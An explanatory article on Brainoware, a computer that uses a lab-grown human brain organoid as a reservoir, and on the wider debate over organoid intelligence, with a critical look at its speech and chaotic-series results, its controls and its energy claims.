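# Brainoware: computing with a human brain organoid, and the debate over organoid intelligence

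## What is Brainoware, and how does brain tissue compute in it?

Brainoware is an experimental computer in which a small piece of lab-grown human brain tissue does part of the processing and ordinary electronics do the rest. Feng Guo, a bioengineer at Indiana University Bloomington, built it with a team that included the graduate student Hongwei Cai. They described it in the journal *Nature Electronics* on 11 December 2023. The tissue is a brain organoid, a millimetre-scale cluster of neurons and other brain cells that researchers grow from human stem cells and that organises itself in some of the ways a developing brain does. It sits on a chip covered in electrodes. Software sends it patterns of electrical pulses, records the activity that follows and learns to interpret that activity as an answer. The team tested whether the system could tell eight speakers apart by their vowels and predict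 the Hénon map, a two-line equation that produces a chaotic series of numbers.

Guo's team built Brainoware in response to the energy that artificial intelligence consumes. Engineers already build "neuromorphic" chips, which copy some features of the brain in silicon, but most of these still work on digital principles and mimic the brain only in part, according to the university's announcement, *Bioengineers building the intersection of organoids and AI with 'Brainoware'*. Guo's team used real neurons instead. Other groups had done so before, mostly with flat cultures, in which neurons grow as a thin layer on a dish. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, argue that organoids should compute better than flat cultures because they have more cells, more cell types and more complex connections. Organoids are also harder and more expensive to grow.

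### Growing the tissue

Jason Tchieu and Mingxia Gu developed the organoid tissue at Cincinnati Children's, a hospital and research centre in Ohio. The tissue is grown from induced pluripotent stem cells (Cincinnati Children's, 2023, *Brain Organoids Power New Wave of Computer Science Innovation*). These are ordinary body cells reprogrammed in a laboratory so that they can turn into any cell type.

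Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual next steps in *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*. The stem cells clump together in small wells with rounded or V-shaped bottoms, forming balls called embryoid bodies. Chemicals that block two signalling pathways at once then push the cells towards becoming neural progenitors, the dividing cells that produce neurons. Technicians embed the balls in a protein gel, commonly Matrigel, and keep them moving in a rotating vessel so that oxygen and nutrients reach them. Some protocols add further signals on a schedule to steer the tissue towards one brain region. Others let the tissue develop without these signals, and the mix of regions varies from one organoid to the next.

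Much of the structure then forms without further instruction. Cavities resembling the brain's ventricles open inside the ball, progenitor cells line them, and new neurons migrate outwards. Neurons typical of the deep layers of the cortex often appear before those of the upper layers. Glia, the non-neuronal cells that support and regulate neurons, usually come later, as they do in an embryo. The process takes one to three months. Brainoware's organoids represented only the cerebral cortex. According to Scimex's *Cyborg brain in a dish can do maths*, they contained early-stage neurons, mature neurons and ventricular zones, which are the progenitor layers around the cavities.

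A conventional organoid has no working blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to diffuse in from the surface, and the core starves and dies as the tissue grows. Huang and colleagues report that laboratories can keep organoids alive for up to a year, but growth typically levels off after several months. The tissue also lacks an immune environment, input from sense organs, a body to move and the long-range connections that join the regions of a brain. Organoids do produce spontaneous electrical activity, sometimes with rhythms across the whole network, but Huang and colleagues warn against equating this with the activity of developed brain circuits. Brainoware therefore uses a network of living neurons that has no means of its own to see, hear or act.

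### Reservoir computing

Nobody can program an organoid in the ordinary sense, because its wiring is unknown and no instrument can set its synapses, the connections between neurons, one by one. Guo's team instead used reservoir computing, a method that leaves the complicated part of a system alone and trains only a simple final layer.

The method goes back to two models of the early 2000s, the echo state network of Jaeger and the liquid state machine of Maass and colleagues, whose shared idea *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) sets out. Both models use recurrent neural networks, in which connections form loops, so that past activity feeds back into present activity. Their inventors did not train all those connections. They fixed them at random and trained only the weights that read the network's activity. In general form:

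x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = W x(t)

Here u(t) is the input at time t, and x(t) is the reservoir's state, a list of numbers describing its activity at that moment. The function f is the rule that carries the reservoir from one state to the next. The output y(t) is a sum of the numbers in x(t), weighted by the values in the table W. This step is the readout. To train it, the computer uses examples with known answers to find the W that minimizes the squared errors. This is linear regression, which is quick and doesn't require knowing f.

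For this to work, the reservoir has to be nonlinear. A linear reservoir would only produce weighted sums of its inputs, and regression would only combine those into another weighted sum. Suppose the task is to detect whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on, where 0 means off and 1 means on. No weighted sum of a and b, even with a constant added, gives the right answer in all four cases. But if the reservoir's state also contains the product ab, the sum a + b − 2ab gets every case right. A nonlinear reservoir produces many such mixtures of its inputs by reacting to them, and regression picks out the useful ones. *Novel implementations for reservoir computing* (2023) describes this as mapping the input into a higher-dimensional space, where a problem that was not linearly solvable becomes so.

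The reservoir also needs fading memory, which means its present state must carry traces of recent inputs that die away over time. A simple example is a reservoir whose state is a single number x, updated by the rule x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t), where u is the input. An input that arrived k steps before the latest one has weight aᵏ in the state. If a is 0.5, an input ten steps old has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original weight. If a is 0, the reservoir keeps only the latest input and cannot follow a sequence, such as the changing sound of a voice. If a is 1.1, old inputs grow until they outweigh new ones. In a large artificial network, the "spectral radius" of the connection matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) plays roughly the role of a, and the working rule in *Reservoir Computing* (2025) is to keep it close to 1 or below.

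Too little nonlinearity leaves the states too simple to be useful, while overly complex dynamics can erase the memory. *Emergent Physical Intelligence in Biomimetic Scale Metabeams* (2026) treats this trade-off as the main limit on performance.

Physical systems can meet both requirements too. The first equation requires only that a system's next state depend on its present state and on what acts on it, which is true of almost any physical system. *An introduction to reservoir computing* (2024) concludes that a large variety of physical systems can serve as reservoirs, within practical limits. Researchers have proposed optical devices, magnetic devices and even a bucket of water, according to *Spatial Analysis of Physical Reservoir Computers* (2021). In the bucket, ripples from different disturbances mix and then die down, which provides both the nonlinearity and the fading memory. *An Overview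 of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* counts cultured networks of living neurons among the possible reservoirs because a neuron fires fully or not at all, which makes its response strongly nonlinear. If a bucket of water can do this job, success at it is weak evidence that anything like thinking goes on in the medium.

### One signal through the system

A conventional computer first converts the input, such as a short recording of a man pronouncing a vowel, into a pattern of electrical pulses. The pattern is both spatial (which electrodes deliver pulses) and temporal (the intervals between pulses). Li and colleagues list Brainoware among the systems that use both to carry information. They also cite it for its pulse shape, a negative voltage followed by a positive one, which evokes a network response more efficiently than other shapes. Laboratories typically keep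 the amplitude below 500 millivolts, taking into account safety, long-term stability and effectiveness.

The pulses enter the organoid through a multielectrode array, a chip with tiny electrodes that both stimulate tissue and record from it. Brainoware's array has thousands of electrodes, with a single organoid on top. A neuron at rest has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane. If a pulse raises that to around −50, the neuron fires a brief electrical spike. The spike travels to other neurons and causes some of them to fire, while inhibitory signals keep others quiet. The resulting activity depends on the pulses, the wiring and what the network was already doing. In the notation above, the tissue computes f without software.

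The electrodes then pick up the spikes as small voltage changes outside the cells. Recording systems of this kind usually sample the signal about 25,000 times a second. Current from the stimulating pulses also spreads to the recording electrodes and can hide the neurons' signals. Software has to remove this artifact, for instance by subtracting a template of its typical shape, but a badly aligned template can also remove real spikes. Another algorithm then detects the spikes, and the software counts how many occur in a given stretch of time. These firing rates make up the state x that the readout receives.

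The team decoded the organoid's activity with ordinary statistics. For the Hénon map, it fed the firing rates into linear regression. For the voices, it used logistic regression, which forms one weighted sum per speaker, converts the sums into probabilities and picks the likeliest speaker. In *Biological neuromorphic computing using brain organoids*, a later conference abstract, Guo describes the same arrangement, with silicon hardware as the input and output layers, the organoid as the reservoir between them, and training applied to the output layer. Nothing in the organoid corresponds to a speaker's name until the regression, which runs in software, has learned which firing patterns go with which voice.

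The readout also captures only part of the organoid's activity. The array is flat and rigid, while the organoid is soft and roughly round, so the electrodes reach only a shallow layer of neurons at the surface. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, judge that most of the deeper network goes unused. That may be slightly too strong, since deep neurons can still influence the surface ones through their connections, but the regression has no direct access to them. Sun and colleagues therefore want flexible, three-dimensional electrodes. They add that oxygen moves poorly through the gel beneath the organoid, which helps to kill its core and shortens the device's working life.

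### Testing the organoid as a reservoir

A particular piece of tissue may not have the properties a reservoir needs, so Guo's team tested for them. They varied the voltage and duration of the pulses and measured how strongly the neurons fired. Sun and colleagues report that the response rose with stimulation but not in proportion to it, which is the nonlinearity the method requires. Guo's team also recorded how the activity decayed after stimulation stopped. Sun and colleagues consider the organoid to have the "echo state" property, a term from Jaeger's networks for the gradual fading of past influences.

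Another group later studied how such tissue responds in more detail in *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*. The experiment used human forebrain organoids on eight-electrode arrays belonging to FinalSpark, a Swiss company that gives researchers remote access to organoids. Trains of four or more pulses reliably increased the number of spikes, especially at higher amplitudes. Pulse duration mainly affected timing and had only a secondary effect on the size of the response. The organoids and electrodes differed from Brainoware's, so the details may not carry over, but the result makes it less likely that the uneven response was peculiar to one laboratory's tissue.

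The decay is harder to interpret. It shows that a pulse leaves a trace, which is necessary for memory, but activity could linger without revealing which pulse caused it. Memory capacity, the standard measure, is stricter because it tests whether a readout can reconstruct the input from k steps earlier, for increasing k. Predicting the Hénon map requires little memory, because each new number depends on the square of the current one and on the one before it. A reservoir that supplied a squared term and one step of memory would be sufficient for the task.

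### What "adaptive" and "unsupervised" mean here

The description so far would also fit a non-living reservoir, such as a bucket of water. Guo claims more for the organoid, which he calls "an adaptive living reservoir" that conducts "unsupervised learning". In a standard reservoir, f stays the same. Living neurons are plastic, meaning that activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so stimulating the tissue can change how it responds next time. The rule could be written as f_θ, where θ stands for the strengths of the connections. In this description, the computer adjusts W during training to fit the right answers, while the tissue changes θ through its own biology.

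"Unsupervised" refers to the second of these. In machine learning, the word describes learning from data that come without the right answers. The organoid received pulses that encoded the vowels, but no signal indicating who was speaking or whether the last guess had been correct. Only the regression received the speakers' names. Brainoware as a whole is a supervised system with an unsupervised component, and headlines about a "brain" that learned to recognise voices do not distinguish the component from the system. Other experiments do give the cells feedback on the outcome. In a ping-pong game that Li and colleagues describe, a flat culture of neurons received a particular burst of stimulation after each hit or miss.

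The direct sign of adaptation in Brainoware was a change in functional connectivity, a statistical measure of which parts of the network tend to be active together. Sun and colleagues report that this change occurred during training, while accuracy on the voice task rose from about 51% to 78%.

Adaptation can make the readout less accurate. A fixed reservoir with fading memory ends up in the same state whenever it receives the same long sequence of inputs, and the readout relies on that. If the tissue has changed since the computer fitted the weights, the same vowel may produce different firing, and the computer may misclassify it using the old weights. The regression then has to be fitted again. Changes in the synapses help if they make the responses to different voices easier to separate, but with no right answers to guide them, they could just as well make the responses harder to separate.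 To show that plasticity was behind the improvement, the team had to compare normal organoids with ones in which it had inhibited synaptic plasticity.

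## What did the two experiments show, and how much did the organoid contribute?

Training raised accuracy in normal organoids but not in those with inhibited plasticity, and Guo's team took this as a sign that the normal tissue had learned. The significance of that conclusion depends partly on how difficult the two tasks were. A score of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how simpler systems perform on the same problem.

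### Telling eight speakers apart

The team used 240 recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels. For each recording, Brainoware had to identify the speaker. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Accuracy started at about 51% with a fresh organoid and rose to 78% after two days of training (Li and colleagues give 78.0% ± 5.2%).

Some press accounts describe a different task. The New York Times (2025) reported that the computer guessed which of two vowels someone had said. That would put chance at 50% and make 78% look much weaker than it was. Inquirer Technology's *Scientists built a “brain-computer”* (2023) describes Brainoware as picking out one particular person's voice.

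Brainoware started at 51% accuracy, before the organoid had any training. A readout with arbitrary weights would score around 12.5%, so the computer must already have fitted its weights to the fresh organoid's responses. More than half of Brainoware's final advantage over chance, 38.5 of 65.5 points, therefore came from plain reservoir computing, with untrained tissue and a regression. Only the 27 points gained over the two days of training might reflect learning in the organoid.

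The recordings appear to come from Japanese Vowels, a public set of 640 clips in which nine men say the vowel sequence "ae". *Comparison of echo state network output layer classification methods on noisy data* (2017) gives the standard split as 270 clips for training, 30 from each speaker, and the rest for testing. Guo's team used 240 clips, probably the training clips of eight of the men. The set is less popular than collections of spoken digits, according to *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024), but enough groups have used it to allow a rough comparison.

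Software reservoirs come close to solving the task. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) cites a network of 1,000 units that got two test clips wrong and a combination of 1,000 tiny networks that got none wrong. *Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (Bruna, Dale and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy reached its maximum with reservoirs of moderate size. Results from physical reservoirs vary more. *Efficient Optimisation of Physical Reservoir Computers using only a Delayed Input* (2024) reports an error rate of 3.8% for a 100-node device made of optical and electronic parts. Adding a delayed copy of the input reduced this to 1.7%. *Classification of time-domain waveforms using a speckle-based optical reservoir computer* (2019) reports 81.5% accuracy for another optical device and 98% for a simulated reservoir of similar size. Brainoware's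 accuracy of 78% is close to that of the last device and far below the other results.

The comparison puts the organoid at some disadvantage. Eight speakers are slightly easier to tell apart than nine, but Brainoware probably had fewer clips to train on, since some of the 240 had to be kept for testing. Bruna and colleagues' networks also received 12 precise numbers for every time step of a clip, whereas an organoid receives pulses through electrodes and responds with noisy spikes. Some information is presumably lost before the tissue responds. Li and colleagues report a more favourable result, in which Brainoware did significantly better than logistic regression and about as well as an artificial neural network, with less data. Freethink's *Cyborg computer combining AI and human brain cells really works* calls it less accurate than a conventional AI system. Both can be right, because a network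 trained on very little data performs much worse than the best software on the full benchmark.

The task also barely tests memory. In preliminary simulations, Bruna and colleagues found that a simple echo state network's accuracy did not depend on the order of the slices of sound within a clip, so they treated the clips as equivalent to still images. The organoid may therefore not have needed any fading memory to recognise the speakers.

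### Predicting the Hénon map

The second task was to predict a series of numbers that follows this rule:

x(k+1) = 1 − 1.4x(k)² + 0.3x(k−1)

If the series starts with 0 and 1, the third number is 1 − 1.4 × 1² + 0.3 × 0 = −0.4. The fourth is 1 − 1.4 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.076, and the fifth is −0.741. The series is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow. If the second number is 1.001 instead of 1, the twelfth is about 0.28 instead of −0.18. Long-range predictions therefore soon fail, but anyone who knows the rule can easily calculate the next number.

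Linear regression on the raw numbers fails because the rule squares the present number. In the same series, −0.4 comes after 1, 1.18 after −0.29, and −0.18 after −1.05. High and low numbers both lead to low ones, while numbers near zero lead to high ones, so no straight line fits. The rule's last term also requires memory of the previous number. If the present number is 0.5, the next is 0.95 when the previous number was 1, but 0.35 when it was −1. If a reservoir's state contains x(k)² and x(k−1), the weights −1.4 and 0.3, plus a constant of 1, predict the next number exactly.

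Guo's team trained Brainoware on this task once a day for four days. Li and colleagues list its score beside those of several software methods, including two artificial neural networks. Only one of the networks has long short-term memory (LSTM), a component that lets a network retain information over many steps.

| Method | Training rounds | Regression score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | – | 0.1283 |
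| Neural network without LSTM | 50 | 0.5442 |
| Brainoware | 4 | 0.8233 |
| Neural network with LSTM | 50 | 0.8934 |
| Software reservoir (echo state network) | – | 0.9397 |

Brainoware was somewhat less accurate than the LSTM network, scoring 0.82 against 0.89, but it had 4 rounds of training and the network had 50. Accounts of this comparison differ in emphasis. Li and colleagues call the two results similar. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, call the organoids' performance comparable and add that the LSTM network needed 50 rounds to outperform them. Inquirer Technology describes Brainoware as less accurate.

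All three sources mistakenly describe this as a saving of more than 90%, or about 90%, in training time. Brainoware's four rounds took four days, whereas an ordinary computer can train a small LSTM network for 50 rounds on a series like this in minutes. The software reservoir is a more informative comparison than the LSTM because it uses the same method as Brainoware, with a simulated network in place of the tissue. It had the best score of all and is trained with a single regression.

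If Brainoware's regression score follows the usual definition, it is good evidence of a nonlinear transformation, which linear regression lacked, but it does not show that the organoid remembered anything. A regression score is normally the share of the variation in the series that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Suppose a system computes the square exactly but has no memory. When it predicts the next number, it misses only the term 0.3x(k−1). That term has 0.3², or 9%, of the variance of the series, so the system would still score 0.91, which is higher than Brainoware's score.

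Much simpler hardware can do the task. In *Versatile and Robust Reservoir Computing with PWM‐Driven Heterogenous R–C Circuits*, Ma, Yi and colleagues (2025) built a reservoir from eight resistor-capacitor pairs, which passed 40 values to the readout. Its normalised error on the Hénon map was 0.021. Under the most common definition of normalised error, Brainoware's score corresponds to an error of about 0.42.

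Their circuits also show how easy it is to credit the wrong component. A resistor and a capacitor respond linearly to the height of a voltage pulse, and when Ma and colleagues simulated a circuit with inputs encoded as pulse heights, it could not reproduce another chaotic series. It succeeded once they encoded each number as the *width* of a pulse, because that encoding supplied the nonlinearity. Brainoware also converts its inputs into pulses, so beating linear regression on the raw numbers does not by itself prove that the tissue supplied the nonlinearity.

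### How much of the work did the tissue do?

In the control without an organoid, the regression was applied directly to the unprocessed input. It did much worse than Brainoware on the Hénon map, and Li and colleagues report a significant gap on the voices too. The regression therefore could not have produced Brainoware's scores from the unprocessed input alone. To rule out the encoding as an explanation for the gap, the researchers would also have to run the regression on the same pulse patterns that the organoid received.

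Research on spoken digits shows how much preprocessing can contribute. Software usually splits a recording into frequency bands before it reaches a reservoir. In *Role of non-linear data processing on speech recognition task*, Abreu Araujo, Riou and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of this step by training a linear classifier directly on the filtered sound of 500 recordings, with no reservoir. With a filter modelled on the inner ear, the classifier recognised up to 95.8% of the digits. With a purely linear filter, it did no better than chance (10%). Adding a reservoir of magnetic oscillators improved accuracy only slightly with the first filter, but accounted for most of the accuracy with the second. Abreu Araujo and colleagues therefore propose judging hardware by its gain over the filter alone. *Spoken Digit Recognition and Speaker Classification* (2026) similarly compares results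 with and without the ear-like filter, and with and without its device, which computes with ripples of magnetism.

The question of how much the organoid contributed also applies to the voices in the Japanese Vowels dataset, because the standard clips come as frequency features that software has already extracted from the sound. The overall accuracy of 78% depends on those features, the encoding, the tissue and the regression.

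In *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing*, Sumi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2022) at Tohoku University in Japan designed a sharper control for experiments with living neurons. They grew rat neurons in four small connected squares and made them sensitive to light. They turned recordings of the words "zero" and "one" into moving patterns of light spots, projected these onto the neurons and trained a linear readout on the activity of 60 cells. For comparison, they projected the same patterns onto a bare silicon wafer and trained a second linear readout on the patterns themselves, so the second readout had the same encoding but no neurons.

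Without neurons, the readout's accuracy fell to chance, 50%, when the team trained it on a woman's voice and tested it on a man's, or the reverse. With neurons, accuracy was 64.1% after such a switch and 82.8% when the speaker stayed the same. Sumi and colleagues also repeated the analysis with shuffled labels to see how well a readout could score by fitting noise, and the real scores were significantly higher. The university's summary, *Artificially Cultured Brains Improve Processing of Time Series Data*, also limits the claim to switched speakers. The experiment does not show that a linear classifier needs neurons to tell "zero" from "one" in a voice it was trained on.

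Surprisingly, the neurons helped by blurring the input. In the light patterns, examples of different classes lay almost nine times as far apart as examples of the same class, but in the neurons' responses they lay only 1.2 times as far apart. The neurons blurred many of the details that distinguish one speaker from another, but enough survived to recognise the word in a new voice. Sumi and colleagues suspect that the cells' noise has the same effect as the random variations that programmers often add to training examples so that a machine-learning system does not rely on incidental details. The team could measure this specific contribution from living tissue without assuming that the neurons had learned anything.

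Brainoware's speech task would need its own version of this control, because the task is to tell speakers apart and blurring the differences between them would lower accuracy. Fitting logistic regression to the pulse patterns would show how much of the initial 51% accuracy came from the organoid.

### Did the organoid learn?

The main evidence for learning is that organoids with inhibited plasticity did not improve. If accuracy had risen only because the computer had collected more examples by the second day, or because the contact between tissue and electrodes had improved, these organoids should have improved too. Changes in the synapses were therefore probably necessary for the gain.

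Other explanations are still possible. Drugs that inhibit plasticity often affect other processes in a neuron, so the treated organoids could have failed to improve because they fired less, or less reliably. Normal firing rates and an unchanged starting accuracy in those organoids would count against this. The change in functional connectivity is weaker evidence, because organoids keep forming connections as they mature, and days of stimulation could alter those connections regardless of what the pulses encoded.

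It is also unclear what the synaptic changes achieved. Repeated stimulation might make an organoid's responses stronger or more consistent in general, which would help a readout with almost any task. Calling that learning is defensible, but it would be a weaker result than tissue adapting to these particular voices. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving a comparison group of organoids the same number of pulses in scrambled patterns and then testing them on the vowels. If they improved just as much, the improvement would not depend on training with the voices.

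Drift also makes the results harder to interpret. Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Computing with Living Neurons*, measured it in more than 200 experiments with flat cultures of mouse neurons. They presented ten patterns of light pulses for an hour, fitted a readout, and then kept its weights fixed while testing the cultures for 12 hours. Accuracy declined after the first one to two hours. The responses to different patterns were still well separated at about two hours but had collapsed into overlapping clusters by about four. The cause remains unclear.

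Brainoware's speech training lasted two days. If organoids drift about as fast as mouse motor neurons on a flat surface, the computer must have refitted its regression during that time, so the 51% and the 78% would come from different sets of weights. The improvement could still be real, but identifying a speaker would depend on weights that go out of date within hours. Human organoids may be more or less stable than the mouse neurons, and testing one fixed readout over several days would show which.

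The number of organoids matters as well, because living networks differ greatly even when a laboratory prepares them identically. Kim and colleagues used spontaneous activity to sort more than 500 recordings of their cultures into four types. The best type averaged about 80% in the early tests, while the worst performed poorly. In the Tohoku study, accuracy on the spoken digits ranged from 17% to 100% across networks, but each network had only six test trials, so one answer changed its score by 17 points.

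Brainoware's ± 5.2% is narrow compared with these ranges. Its organoids may have been unusually uniform, or the team may have used only a few, picked those that responded well, or calculated the spread over repeated runs on the same tissue. A spread over repeated runs would be of little use for predicting how well another organoid would perform.

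## How was Brainoware received, and has organoid intelligence held up since?

Organoid intelligence got its name less than ten months before Brainoware appeared. Researchers who wanted to compute with brain organoids had met at a workshop at Johns Hopkins University in 2022. On 28 February 2023, Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) presented the idea as a research programme in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*. Lena Smirnova, the lead author, and Thomas Hartung, the corresponding author, both work at Johns Hopkins.

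The field's best-known result at that point came from a flat culture. In 2022 the Melbourne company Cortical Labs reported that neurons in its DishBrain system had learned to play the video game Pong. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* gives their number as 800,000. The ball's position determined which electrodes delivered pulses, and firing in preset regions moved the paddle. According to Talavera and Ulmann, a hit brought a short, regular burst (100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second), while a miss brought four seconds of slower pulses at random places. In theory, neurons change in ways that make their input more predictable, so they should come to favour the firing that leads to hits.

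DishBrain used dissociated cultures, in which the cells had been separated and spread on a chip, as *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* correctly reports. It is therefore evidence about what neurons can do, and only indirectly about organoids. Some accounts, including Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, mistakenly call it an organoid.

The title of the DishBrain paper said that the neurons "learn and exhibit sentience", by which the researchers meant that the cells responded to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. Other neuroscientists objected that most readers understand sentience as the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test. Later work also raised doubts about the word "learn". In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues point to an experiment in which an inanimate hydrogel, connected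 to Pong through electrodes, also improved at the game. Improvement with feedback therefore does not by itself show that neurons have learned in the way a brain does.

### First reactions

Smirnova welcomed Brainoware as confirmation of some key ideas behind biological computing. She said earlier experiments had shown such computing only in flat cell cultures, and Brainoware was the first to show it in a three-dimensional organoid. Arti Ahluwalia, a biomedical engineer at the University of Pisa, expected systems like Brainoware to help researchers model disorders such as Alzheimer's disease, test drugs and toxic substances, and one day replace animals in brain research.

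Smirnova led the paper that named the field and Ahluwalia edited that paper, so neither was a detached observer. This makes it more telling that Ahluwalia placed the main value outside computing. Guo said the next steps were to find out whether organoids can be adapted to more complex tasks and to make them more stable and reliable. Smirnova said these aims conflict because harder tasks will need larger organoids, which are harder to keep alive.

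### Could neurons make a general-purpose computer?

Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, predicts that organoids will never match silicon AI and calls the effort "fundamentally misguided". He told The New York Times that neurons evolved for specific biological tasks, so nobody can make an all-purpose computer from them. Guo's reply in the same article is about keeping organoids alive. He calls such obstacles "typical engineering problems" and sees no other challenge once the tissue is stable. This does not answer Zador's objection, which would apply even if organoids lived indefinitely.

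Reservoir computing offers a better answer, because the readout handles the specific task and the neurons don't have to be all-purpose. But the tissue then has to be compared with every other reservoir, including the eight resistor-capacitor pairs that were used to predict the Hénon map. Neurons are worth the trouble of keeping alive only if they can do something such circuits cannot. The obvious candidate is learning, but Zador questions how flexibly neurons in a dish can learn.

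Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who uses organoids to study disease, objects to describing them as intelligent. "Attributing intelligence to cells in a dish is ludicrous," he told The New York Times, adding that the publicity far exceeded the results. He was talking about start-ups that want to build AI computers around organoids, such as Biological Black Box in Baltimore, which says it is building "a new computing life form". A defender could reply that "organoid intelligence" names a goal, and that computer scientists have long applied the word "intelligence" to narrow skills such as playing chess. This defence works for a research programme but less well for advertising, such as Cortical Labs' claim that its chips create "an intelligence that learns intuitively".

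Even people within the field disagree about its prospects. According to Spichak, Hartung thinks a biocomputer might need several years of training, much as a person does, which would limit its uses. He also thinks the research could help engineers design better brain-like chips. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, expects that in ten years biocomputers will be far more useful than quantum computers are today, though he considers training them the biggest unsolved problem.

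### The energy argument

The usual case for organoid computing starts from the efficiency of the human brain. Talavera and Ulmann compare it with Frontier, a supercomputer that performs about 1.35 × 10¹⁸ operations a second using 24.6 megawatts. The brain uses about 20 watts, and estimates of its processing power range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. By those figures, the brain is between a thousand and a million times as efficient. That wide range shows how uncertain it is to count a brain's activity in computer operations at all.

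An organoid also lacks a brain's efficiency. It contains around 10⁵ cells, about a millionth of the number in a brain, and it depends on equipment to keep it warm, feed it and remove its waste, as a body does for a brain. Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a machine that combines a neuron culture with such equipment, so its power consumption gives a rough idea of the overhead. The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* reports the company's figures of about 25 watts per unit and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack.

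The machine's 25 watts comes to about 125 microwatts per neuron with the 200,000 neurons that Cortical Labs has used in one demonstration. A human brain, with 86 billion neurons, uses about 0.0002 microwatts per neuron, so the machine needs roughly half a million times as much power per neuron. That ratio is close to the brain's largest advantage over Frontier in Talavera and Ulmann's comparison. The power per neuron would fall if the same equipment supported a much larger culture, but larger pieces of tissue need better ways to deliver oxygen, which would add equipment.

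Other claims about energy are harder to reconcile with these figures. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* repeats a claim by the head of Cortical Labs that a CL1 needs less power than a handheld calculator. A pocket calculator runs on less than a thousandth of a watt, so the claim cannot apply to a 25-watt machine, although it might apply to the neurons alone. Spichak calls biocomputers more efficient than any supercomputer but concedes that exact measurements are scarce. The supporting figure is that a rat brain consumes "30 watts of power a day", but watts already measure energy per unit of time, and 30 watts is more than a human brain uses.

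A fair test would measure the energy needed to complete a task at a given accuracy, including the energy used by the incubator, the pumps and the computer that encodes the input and runs the readout. It would also count idle time, because an organoid, unlike a chip, needs feeding even when it isn't in use. For tasks as small as Brainoware's, ordinary electronics would almost certainly use less energy. The energy argument for organoids depends on the overhead growing much more slowly than the computing power as the tissue gets larger.

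### Keeping the tissue alive, uniform and readable

Organoids in computing systems last from about 100 days to 15 months or more, according to Talavera and Ulmann. The New York Times describes organoids in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard that are seven years old and still maturing, so Guo has some grounds for treating organoid death as an engineering problem. But Arlotta's organoids grew without outside stimulation, whereas a computer has to stimulate its tissue constantly. Tissue can also stay alive while responding less and less.

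Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, observed such a decline. They placed human organoids on arrays of 4,096 electrodes and gave two of them ten pulses a day on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. A third organoid of the same age, first stimulated on day 7, responded that day at about 93% of the electrodes, compared with about 10% for the other two. The first pulse of the day still produced a strong response in the repeatedly stimulated organoids, but they could no longer sustain it over the session. In one of them, the average response had fallen from about 32,000 extra spikes to 8,500.

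This result is a warning, but with only one organoid for comparison, it cannot be generalized. Brainoware's accuracy, by contrast, improved over two days of stimulation, so the strength and pattern of the pulses may matter a great deal. Nadimi and colleagues also observed that each pulse set off a nearly simultaneous burst across the whole network, with distant electrodes responding as early as near ones. This is just as relevant to reservoir computing, because if thousands of electrodes all pick up much the same burst, they give the readout far fewer than thousands of useful numbers.

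Another problem is that organoids differ, so a readout fitted to one will not normally work on the next. Arlotta and other researchers have developed recipes that reliably produce near-identical organoids, which should help. But organoids with the same mix of cells may still have different connections, which the readout depends on.

Engineers have made more progress on another limitation, that flat electrodes reach only one side of an organoid. City University of Hong Kong's *Full-coverage 3D Neural Interface Unlocks Whole-organoid Mapping of Human Brain Activity* (2026) describes a porous scaffold that folds itself around a millimetre-sized organoid. Its 240 electrodes cover 91% of the surface, and researchers can address each one separately. This is a large gain in coverage, but the electrodes still sit on the outside, and there are far fewer of them than on Brainoware's chip.

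### Teaching mouse organoids to balance a pole

The best evidence so far that an organoid can learn a task comes from a study published in February 2026 at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Robbins and colleagues connected mouse organoids to a simulation of a cart with a pole hinged to its top. The cart has to move left or right to stop the pole from falling, much as a hand moves to balance a ruler. Pulses to two chosen neurons encoded the pole's angle, and the firing rates of two others set the force on the cart. Each attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees.

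The team gave feedback only between attempts, and only when average performance over the last five attempts was worse than over the last twenty. Under "adaptive" training, a reinforcement-learning algorithm then selected a pair of neurons to stimulate, favouring pairs whose stimulation had preceded improvement. Under "random" training, five randomly chosen neurons received pulses. A third condition had no training signal. Each cycle of attempts lasted 15 minutes and was usually followed by 45 minutes of rest.

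Robbins and colleagues ran 38 experiments on 16 organoids. They counted a cycle as proficient if its better attempts passed a threshold that the best random computer controller reached only 1% of the time. Organoids were proficient in 22.8% of 92 cycles with adaptive training, 4.4% of 68 cycles with random training and 2.3% of 131 cycles without training.

UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* gives a more impressive comparison, 46% against 4.5%. But the 46% comes from separate experiments that used adaptive training throughout, according to the University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*. The 22.8% is better for comparison because it comes from experiments that alternated between conditions.

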